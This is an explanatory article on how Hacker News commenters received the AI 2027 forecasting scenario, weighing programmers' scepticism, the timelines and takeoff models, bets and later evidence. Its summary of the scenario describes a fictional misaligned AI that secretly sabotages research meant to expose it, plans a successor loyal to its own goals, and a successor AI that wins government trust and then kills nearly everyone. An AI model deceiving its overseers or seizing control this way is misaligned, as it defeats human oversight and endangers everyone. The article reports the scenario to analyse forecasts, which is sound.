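# How Hacker News Received the AI 2027 Scenario in April 2025

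## What AI 2027 claimed and how the Hacker News thread began

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. A user named Tenoke posted a link to it on Hacker News the same day. The thread, *AI 2027* (2025), had 949 points and 621 comments in a copy saved in February 2026. Most of the commenters were sceptical.

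Hacker News is a site for sharing and discussing links. The startup investor Y Combinator runs it, and most of its users are programmers. Users vote on both links and comments. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the site ranks a link by dividing its points by a power of the time since submission, and it ranks comments the same way, so a new comment with few votes can appear above an older one with more. User flags, moderator decisions, and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect the order.

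Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They complained that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and they hoped that people who disagreed with them would write their own scenarios.

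### The story

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. They can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better, and sometimes save a programmer hours or even days. By the end of the year, the leading American company is building data centres that could train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. AI 2027 calls this company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, hoping to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company.

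By early 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 in its own research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. *AI 2027* calls this an R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to run, but it applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to growth in compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate in the story, so a multiplier of m makes overall progress about (m + 1)/2 times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which *AI 2027* puts at about 5.

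A high multiplier also means that research reaches its limits sooner. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years of work, research with a multiplier of 100 would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

In mid-2026 the Chinese government decides to catch up in AI. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The government starts to nationalise AI research, pools the work of Chinese AI companies under DeepCent and sends most new chips to one protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. In late 2026, a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the American job market for junior software engineers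 into turmoil.

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and in February Chinese spies steal it. AI 2027 describes one way the theft might happen, in which the spies use an insider's credentials to access some 25 servers, copy about 4% of the model file from each, and finish the active part of the operation in less than two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

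In the scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a paper published with the scenario, gives a stricter definition. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't cover choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become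 bottlenecks.

The takeoff comes next. This is the period in which AI that speeds up AI research leads from automated coding to superintelligence. Better models do research faster, which produces still better models. AI 2027 dates the stages as follows.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
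| Superhuman AI researcher | All the cognitive work of AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best humans | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 expressed much less confidence in its forecast beyond 2026 than in the part up to the end of that year, which largely extended existing trends. It said the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower.

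The next part of the scenario is about whether OpenBrain can control its own AI. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than the ones its developers tried to give it. It quietly sabotages research that might expose this, and it plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals. Researchers notice warning signs, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

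In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the American government's trust with excellent advice and by 2028 is directing the construction of robot factories. China's AI is misaligned too. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning humans can read. This produces a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials and strikes a bargain with China's weaker, misaligned AI.

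Lifland and his coauthors thought the race ending was more plausible. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained why they wrote another. They wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months was too short to solve the alignment problem, but they could not find one with believable geopolitics.

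### What the year in the title meant

The year in the title was the authors' modal year for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning the single most likely one, though it is easy to read as a flat prediction. Their median years, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been "annoying". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about eighty out of a hundred ways things might go would be slower.

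An invented forecast makes the difference between the two measures plain. Suppose that someone spreads the chances of a superhuman coder's arrival like this:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8% | 75% |
| Later, or never | 25%, thinly spread | 100% |

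The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still give 70% odds that 2027 will end without a superhuman coder. The median is later than the mode because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed for decades.

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on the same paper, had a median of 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained why the company expected a later date, but accepted that 2027 was one of the most likely years in the models.

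Little of this was prominent at launch. In their original foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and did not mention modes or medians. They added a note about the modal year to the website in November 2025. Early in 2026, after several newspapers had reported that the group was pushing back its date, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* insisted that the group had never been confident of 2027, but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Commenters who read the title as a firm prediction therefore had some excuse, though at least one had read Alexander's caveats and dismissed them as hedging. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the actual pace of events at about 70–90% of the scenario's.

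Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions, then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. Always choosing the most likely event would have made the story too tame. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

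### The forecasts behind the story

AI 2027 included five supporting forecasts, which covered timelines (when the superhuman coder would arrive), takeoff (how fast AI would improve after that), compute, the goals that AI systems might develop, and the security of AI companies against theft. The commenter ddp26 complained that many people in Tenoke's thread were "reacting only to the narrative" and urged them to argue with the research, which ddp26 said was the basis for the story. Elsewhere ddp26 pointed out that the forecasts gave ranges of dates, and that the research was consistent with a similar story unfolding over eight to ten years instead of two.

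The complaint was reasonable. At least one critic admitted to not finishing the story, and the ranges show that the authors were not certain of their dates. But the story did not simply follow from the research. Lifland told AXRP that the authors did most of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story, and that they did much the same with their best guess about AI goals. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or making the takeoff twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two papers mainly explained the reasoning behind a story whose dates the authors had already chosen.

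### The range of opinion

The bluntest commenters thought the scenario was not worth debating. The user infecto stopped reading partway through, calling it mostly fantasy and the charts beside the text "entirely fiction". Another user, ks2048, thought the portrayal of a White House weighing its options sanely showed that the scenario was fiction.

Others had technical doubts. ikerino found the opening paragraphs reasonable but thought the rest soon read like science fiction and described the fastest development imaginable. One commenter, who claimed to be a machine-learning researcher, did not believe that enlarging current language models would ever let them do every kind of physical or intellectual work, and expected specialised tools instead. Several programmers reported that AI-written code took up more of their time than it saved.

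Many commenters accepted part of the story. One read the compute forecast and found the hardware numbers "pretty reasonable", but thought that superintelligence might need ten to a thousand times more computing power than the forecast assumed. Another thought the timeline was too slow because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing 90% of their code. The commenter zmj answered the complaint about science fiction by saying that the AI of 2025 would have sounded like science fiction three years earlier.

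A smaller group was alarmed. MaxfordAndSons, who said they knew little about how AI works, could not judge the projections but found the race ending "chilling". sivaragavan thought nothing could be ruled out, but that AI 2027 underestimated how hard people would resist for political reasons. achierius accused OpenAI and Anthropic of a crime for starting a race that had deprived the world of years of preparation.

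It is impossible to say how many readers held each of these views. Commenters chose to take part, and some posted repeatedly (a user called arduanika did so at least five times), so the 621 comments came from fewer than 621 people. The surviving copies do not include votes for individual comments, which might have shown which arguments the silent readers favoured. The 949 points are for the link, which people may have upvoted because they found it interesting or because they thought it worth attacking. Many of the comments date from the first two days, before anyone had much time to read the supporting papers. Nobody surveyed programmers at large, and the thread is no substitute for that. It is better evidence of which objections technically minded readers quickly raised in April 2025, and of how well they argued them.

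## Whether AI would match the best programmers by 2027

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Most programmers in the thread judged that date by the tools they had at work. The sceptics among them generally argued that the models of April 2025 wrote code that looked good but that nobody could maintain. They thought this fault came from how language models work, so more training would not fix it and two years was far too short.

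### Code that looked good

The user ahofmann, who writes ordinary business software in the language PHP, put the skeptical case most bluntly in Tenoke's thread. They predicted that large language models would remain tools, would get "slightly, or quite a bit better", and would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. "See you in two years," they added, meaning April 2027. GPT-4 had once frightened ahofmann, who assumed that its training data included a great deal of PHP. By 2025 they were no longer afraid, because fixing a model's code often took longer than writing it by hand. A colleague had just submitted 50 lines of AI-written code, including useless comments and a timer, to do what one styled element on a web page could do.

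Another user, kody, was spending more and more time fixing AI-generated code that senior engineers had merged into the team's software. In kody's experience, a model could barely produce the first version of a product and could almost never meaningfully change it afterwards. A student, amarcheschi, had asked Claude and Gemini for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed. Each needed four or five attempts, and Gemini's working version used outdated functions.

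The web developer lumenwrites had the opposite experience. They thought the tools were 60–80% as good as human programmers and asked why progress would stop there. kody replied that this was true only of programmers who copied their answers from the help site Stack Overflow. lumenwrites then made a claim that is easier to test, saying that AI was close to automating 60–80% of the work they would have done by hand two years earlier. If no other work took its place, automating that share of a job would let the worker finish 2.5 to 5 times as fast.

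Controlled trials did not find this. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing in their own projects. With AI they took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown supports ahofmann and kody, though these developers knew their code unusually well and so had less to gain from help. Their misjudgment also casts doubt on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a later study METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. According to the AI Futures Project, METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

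The tools have improved since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. The study had no group working without AI, and its task had a single clear score, unlike maintaining a company's software.

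Automatic scores may also hide the kind of fault that kody complained about. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole rather than with automatic checks.

### Why progress might stop

None of this shows that the method was at fault. lumenwrites wanted a better argument than "it's not very good yet, therefore it won't be any better", and PollardsRho had one. PollardsRho wrote that model quality rises with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each equal improvement multiplies the resources needed. If each step takes ten times the resources of the last, three steps take a thousand times as much. Cars have likewise become more efficient for fifty years but are no closer to running without fuel. PollardsRho expected future gains to be no bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to OpenAI's reasoning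 model o1.

lumenwrites had an answer to this kind of argument, which was that rising costs would stop progress only if algorithms, chips and investment all stopped growing too. There is a further gap in the reasoning. A logarithmic curve says that improvement gets expensive, but it doesn't say whether the money runs out before or after AI matches a good programmer.

burningion located the difficulty in the people giving the instructions. They describe what they want imprecisely, and burningion doubted that models could fill in what was missing without a human to steer them. Non-programmers who used AI did not, after all, get 60–80% of what an expert got from it.

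The student's violin plot led to an exchange about automating the repeated attempts. hiq asked how hard this would be, and jaccola said it would be very hard because it would take a universal checker of correctness. hiq thought a much weaker check would do, since new code that compiles and passes a project's existing tests is usually of some use. lelandbatey objected that even with unlimited retries, models would succeed less often the further they strayed from existing code. Elsewhere in the thread, siliconc0w expected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to keep working in mathematics and to some extent in coding, where a computer can check the answer, but not in fields like law.

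That was a good guess. By 2026, models could often complete very large software engineering tasks if the results were easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The post forecast that by the end of the year models would succeed about half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades, but would reach 90% reliability only on those that would take hours or days. METR (2026) likewise judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

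Judgement has improved more slowly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests, which included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt.

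The sceptics were wrong to think that language models could not get much better at programming, but they were closer to right about the parts of programming that no test can score. A superhuman coder must do those parts well too, because the best engineer at an AI company also decides how a system should fit together.

### Predictions with a date

mitthrowaway2 kept asking sceptics to be specific. They wanted an example of an intellectual task that AI would not manage by 2027, phrased so that everyone could agree in 2027 whether it had come true. One claim in the thread failed almost at once. coolThingsFirst told people to ask the coding tool Cursor for all the prime numbers up to a million that are divisible by 3. The only one is 3, but coolThingsFirst said the tool would write a program to search for them. mysfi tried the question on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got it right. abecedarius had made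 a five-year prediction on Hacker News in 2021 and thought that AI had passed it by early 2025, well ahead of time.

kubb took up the challenge with a list.

| By 2027, AI will not be able to... | Replies in the thread | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a software system that solves a real-world problem | AI already did much of one web developer's work | Wrong where the results are easy to check, arguable elsewhere |
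| Create 3D models, or a sprite sheet (matching images for a 2D game) | Image tools had made consistent sets since 2023, and Claude could operate the 3D program Blender | Already doubtful when kubb wrote it |
| Operate heavy machinery | Bulldozers in mines already did simple cutting under supervision | Open. kubb narrowed it to an excavator building a stretch of road, which anyone could check |
| Teach | lumenwrites learned about new technology from AI every day | Depends on whether helping a learner counts, or only replacing a teacher |
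| Design a building | None | No agreed test: a drawing, or plans that an engineer would approve? |
| Write a compelling novel | None | Readers will not agree on "compelling" |

kubb later offered a stricter test, and promised to admit defeat if AI could replace a teacher or an artist in 2027. That changes the question from what AI can make to whether an employer can do without the person, and it is a much harder thing for AI to achieve.

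ahofmann's own prediction suffers from the same trouble. Almost any improvement could count as "quite a bit better", and people who disagree about AI also disagree about what AGI means. ahofmann was more precise further down. For a model to understand a codebase well enough to add features properly, it would need to run perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times faster and keep much more text in view. That might be feasible "in five or eight years", which means 2030 to 2033. Those were also Lifland's and FutureSearch's median years for the superhuman coder. The milestones are not the same, and ahofmann doubted that such a model would be cheaper than a person, but on dates the two sides were closer than the tone of the thread suggests.

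### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

Defenders of the scenario pointed to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. One commenter in the thread called it "a hell of a called shot". Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date might take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the previous four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared.

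Another commenter was less impressed by the details. The post described models as taking a year to train, when in practice it took weeks, and had most Americans getting their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit. The commenter thought writers on AI risk often make mostly safe, heavily hedged claims so that readers remember the whole piece as correct. A different critic noted that the post contained little about AI taking people's jobs, a common fear by 2025.

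Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast deserves some weight because he published it in advance and anyone could check it. But plenty of people made forecasts about AI that year, and nobody was going to cite the ones that failed. His post also ended before 2027, the harder period to forecast, which he left for a promised sequel that became *AI 2027*. A good forecast of chatbots is therefore only indirect evidence about superhuman coders.

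### The attack on the timelines model

Some critics challenged the mathematics in the supporting research. One of the two methods in the timelines forecast extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In some versions the growth was "superexponential", meaning that each doubling took less time than the one before.

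Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the horizon would be infinite after 50 months whether it began at a minute or an hour. Under ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of five months, going from a minute to an hour takes about 30 months.

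Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, argued that the forecast was so insensitive to its starting point that it could predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from the weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project admitted it had built the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made its influence clearer. It still thought such a trend was a real possibility for recent AI models, though not from a starting point as low as Johnson's. It had also relied more on its other method, which starts from a benchmark and estimates how long AI will take to close the remaining gaps with real work.

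In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a much longer critique of the model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of that critique reached Hacker News. The thread was small, with 38 points in a saved copy, and mostly hostile to the scenario. KaiserPro wrote that fitting one measure to a curve and extending it gives you a model that conforms to your curve. goatlover dismissed talk of AI taking over AI research as speculation, and dinfinity replied that AI had gone from nothing to beating many people at many tasks in under a century.

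Later research gives the critics some support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the apparent acceleration before the scenario's launch may have come from models moving through this easier range. But growth in time horizons did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if this were the whole explanation.

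Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland recalled setting a personal median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and now thought 2030 looked like the better estimate. By then the group had added two other methods of estimating the date, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

### Hedging and bets

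Commenters in the smaller thread also returned to the complaint that the authors had left themselves a way to avoid being held to the scenario. gensym accused them of presenting it as rigorous and then, when criticized, falling back on "it's just a story". tux3 thought this was backwards, since the story was the part open to attack and the authors fell back on the research. mitthrowaway2, who was very worried about AI but thought the scenario did not hold up, expected its defenders to start talking in 2028 about a "long tailed prediction".

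Lifland answered on AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story has value even if the story is unlikely. AI 2027 also invited sceptics to bet against it, and its authors soon accepted two offers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 the new scenario would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". The group joked in a post that it was "basically giving money away to Jan". Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure.

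Given Lifland's median of 2030, Basch had the better side of the first bet. The critics who complained of hedging had a point, because Lifland's range of dates for the superhuman coder was so wide that almost nothing that happened in 2027 could prove the forecast wrong. But the story leading up to the superhuman coder gave figures for 2025 and 2026 that could turn out wrong, and some did.

### How the numbers turned out

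In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so events that took eight months in the scenario took about a year in reality. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July, they raised their 65% estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

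The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

Time horizons are harder to grade because the graph published in 2025 showed a steeper path than the model implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027. The horizon at 80% success was growing 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path that the model produced for that date. The error misled people trying to check the forecast. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), where readers were following the scenario's predictions, β-redex noted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. β-redex took this as strong evidence against the superexponential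 model.

The horizon at 50% success grew some fourteenfold in about a year, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about 50 minutes just before the thread opened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the tests it published in November added much longer tasks.

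A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day and a half of kody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have automatic scoring. METR also compares the models with skilled people who are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario's estimates were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon. This comparison is the most damaging to the scenario, which is about work inside AI companies.

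Their forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier. The forecasts are now mostly for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

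In August, Kokotajlo showed one way of reaching such a date. He assumed that AI was already making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that human engineers would become dispensable at 20 times normal speed. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the date in the spring of 2028. The starting figure is the weak point, because it was based partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, and METR's trial had shown that such reports can be far from the truth.

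The latest revision was much larger. At the start of 2026, Lifland had not expected even automated coding until 2032. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The forecast was based mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

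## Whether automated coding would lead to rapid self-improvement

A superhuman coder would only write code, but the takeoff in AI 2027 requires much more. In the scenario, automating coding speeds up AI research, and AI then learns to do the rest of the research, including choosing which experiments to run. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, and these gains outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. Superintelligence arrives about a year after the superhuman coder.

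In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power for training. They then divided that time by the R&D progress multiplier, which keeps rising along the way.

| Stage | Humans alone | Multiplier during the stage | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
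| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

Ninety-five years of research takes about four and a half months at 250 times normal speed and two and a half weeks at 2,000 times. The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during the last stage, so the 95 years of research takes two months.

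These are medians, and their ranges are very wide. The 80% range for the last stage runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The multipliers are partly guesswork too. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100 times but research as a whole only five times, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. For the multiplier of 25, they tried multiplying the speedups from the separate ways AI might help, but rejected the result, 417, as too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. One relied partly on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and both used answers from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added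 a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Whether AI can do new research

One commenter asked how AI would make the theoretical breakthroughs it needed when nobody had shown that a language model could produce new research in any field. If it couldn't, AI would automate coding and get no further.

Whether automated coding would lead to rapid self-improvement was a fair question in April 2025, but later AI results have answered it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, which shows that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next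 day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presented an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, in less than exponential time. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

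All of these results come from fields where people can check an answer without knowing how to find it. Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. A new AI training method is harder to check, because somebody has to train a model with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The commenter was wrong about new research in general, but mathematical proofs are weak evidence that AI can choose good experiments.

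### Whether the gains would shrink

PollardsRho's argument in Tenoke's thread, that each equal improvement requires more than the last, also applies to the takeoff. AI 2027 assumes that research gets harder, which is why its estimates of the time humans alone would need for each step grow from 4 years to 95. A rapid takeoff depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

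Economists' models of AI progress often use a number called r, which is how many times the AI's research ability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of total effort needs twice as much work as the last. If r is 2, the AI researchers are four times as productive after one doubling, so the next takes half the time. If r is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as productive, so the next takes 1.4 times as long.

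Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast implied an r of about 4, which would make each doubling take an eighth as long as the one before. They reported that Tom Davidson, whose model they had adapted, put r at 2 in 2022 but later lowered it to 1.2, a value that would make each doubling only 13% shorter than the last. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI thought r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for the computing power and data that experiments need. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the lower estimates mostly measured how little computing power new methods needed to match old results, and so missed abilities that the old methods could not reach with any amount of computing power.

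PollardsRho gave no figure for r, and a logarithmic curve is not enough to determine one. The curve shows how a model's quality depends on the resources that go into it, but not how much research a slightly better model can do.

### Data and contact with the world

Several commenters thought AI would run out of training data. One of them, kittikitti, expected computing power to grow faster than the data supply and thought synthetic (AI-generated) data would help only up to a point. Others replied that companies had barely used video, and that reasoning models were already learning from worked solutions written by AI.

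The machine-learning researcher who doubted that language models could do everything objected more specifically that reinforcement learning needs a series of scored problems, each a little harder than the last, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. Programming exercises with good tests provide such a series, but most interesting problems don't because they are open-ended.

Another commenter extended this to science as a whole, arguing that language models produce ideas easily but that only mathematics and code let those ideas be checked easily. In other fields, the commenter said, someone has to run an experiment, and the easy experiments were done long ago. The commenter also said that no company could develop superintelligence in secret, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, because humanity as a whole tests ideas faster than any one group can. Someone else replied that software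 might be enough to start with, since an AI that was good at software could improve its own infrastructure and perhaps design better models.

The same argument came up in a May 2025 Hacker News thread, *The "AI 2027" Scenario: How realistic is it?*, about a critique of the scenario by the AI sceptic Gary Marcus. The user api compared self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine. api argued that humans learned what they know by living in the world, and did not see how an AI could get beyond human knowledge by thinking alone. But api accepted that an AI no cleverer than a person could seem superhuman if it were tireless and completely focused.

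tux3 replied that programs had become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves, with no more contact with nature than someone solving sudokus. Code has no clear winner, but an AI can run it and see roughly whether it works. tux3 thought new exercises would not run out until AI was far beyond human level. skywhopper objected that Go is a finite game with none of the ambiguity of the real world, and mrandish wrote that a brilliant brain in a vat might come up with new answers but could not tell which were correct. tux3's response was to leave the physical world until later, when AI programmers that had improved themselves would be better able to deal with it.

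tux3 had the better argument as far as AI research is concerned. An AI that proposes a new training method can try it on a small model and get a real answer without leaving the data centre. mrandish's point is much stronger against the later parts of the scenario, where superintelligence transforms medicine and industry within a few years. But experiments in a data centre still take time and chips, and an AI that thinks 30 times faster does not make the chips run any faster.

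### How many AI researchers the chips could run

One commenter who found the hardware forecasts reasonable calculated how many AI researchers they implied, assuming a model with 10 trillion parameters. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^13 in total. A person thinking at ten words a second produces about 15 tokens a second, so matching that pace takes 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or 300 teraflops. The commenter estimated that this was a tenth of an H100 chip's capacity.

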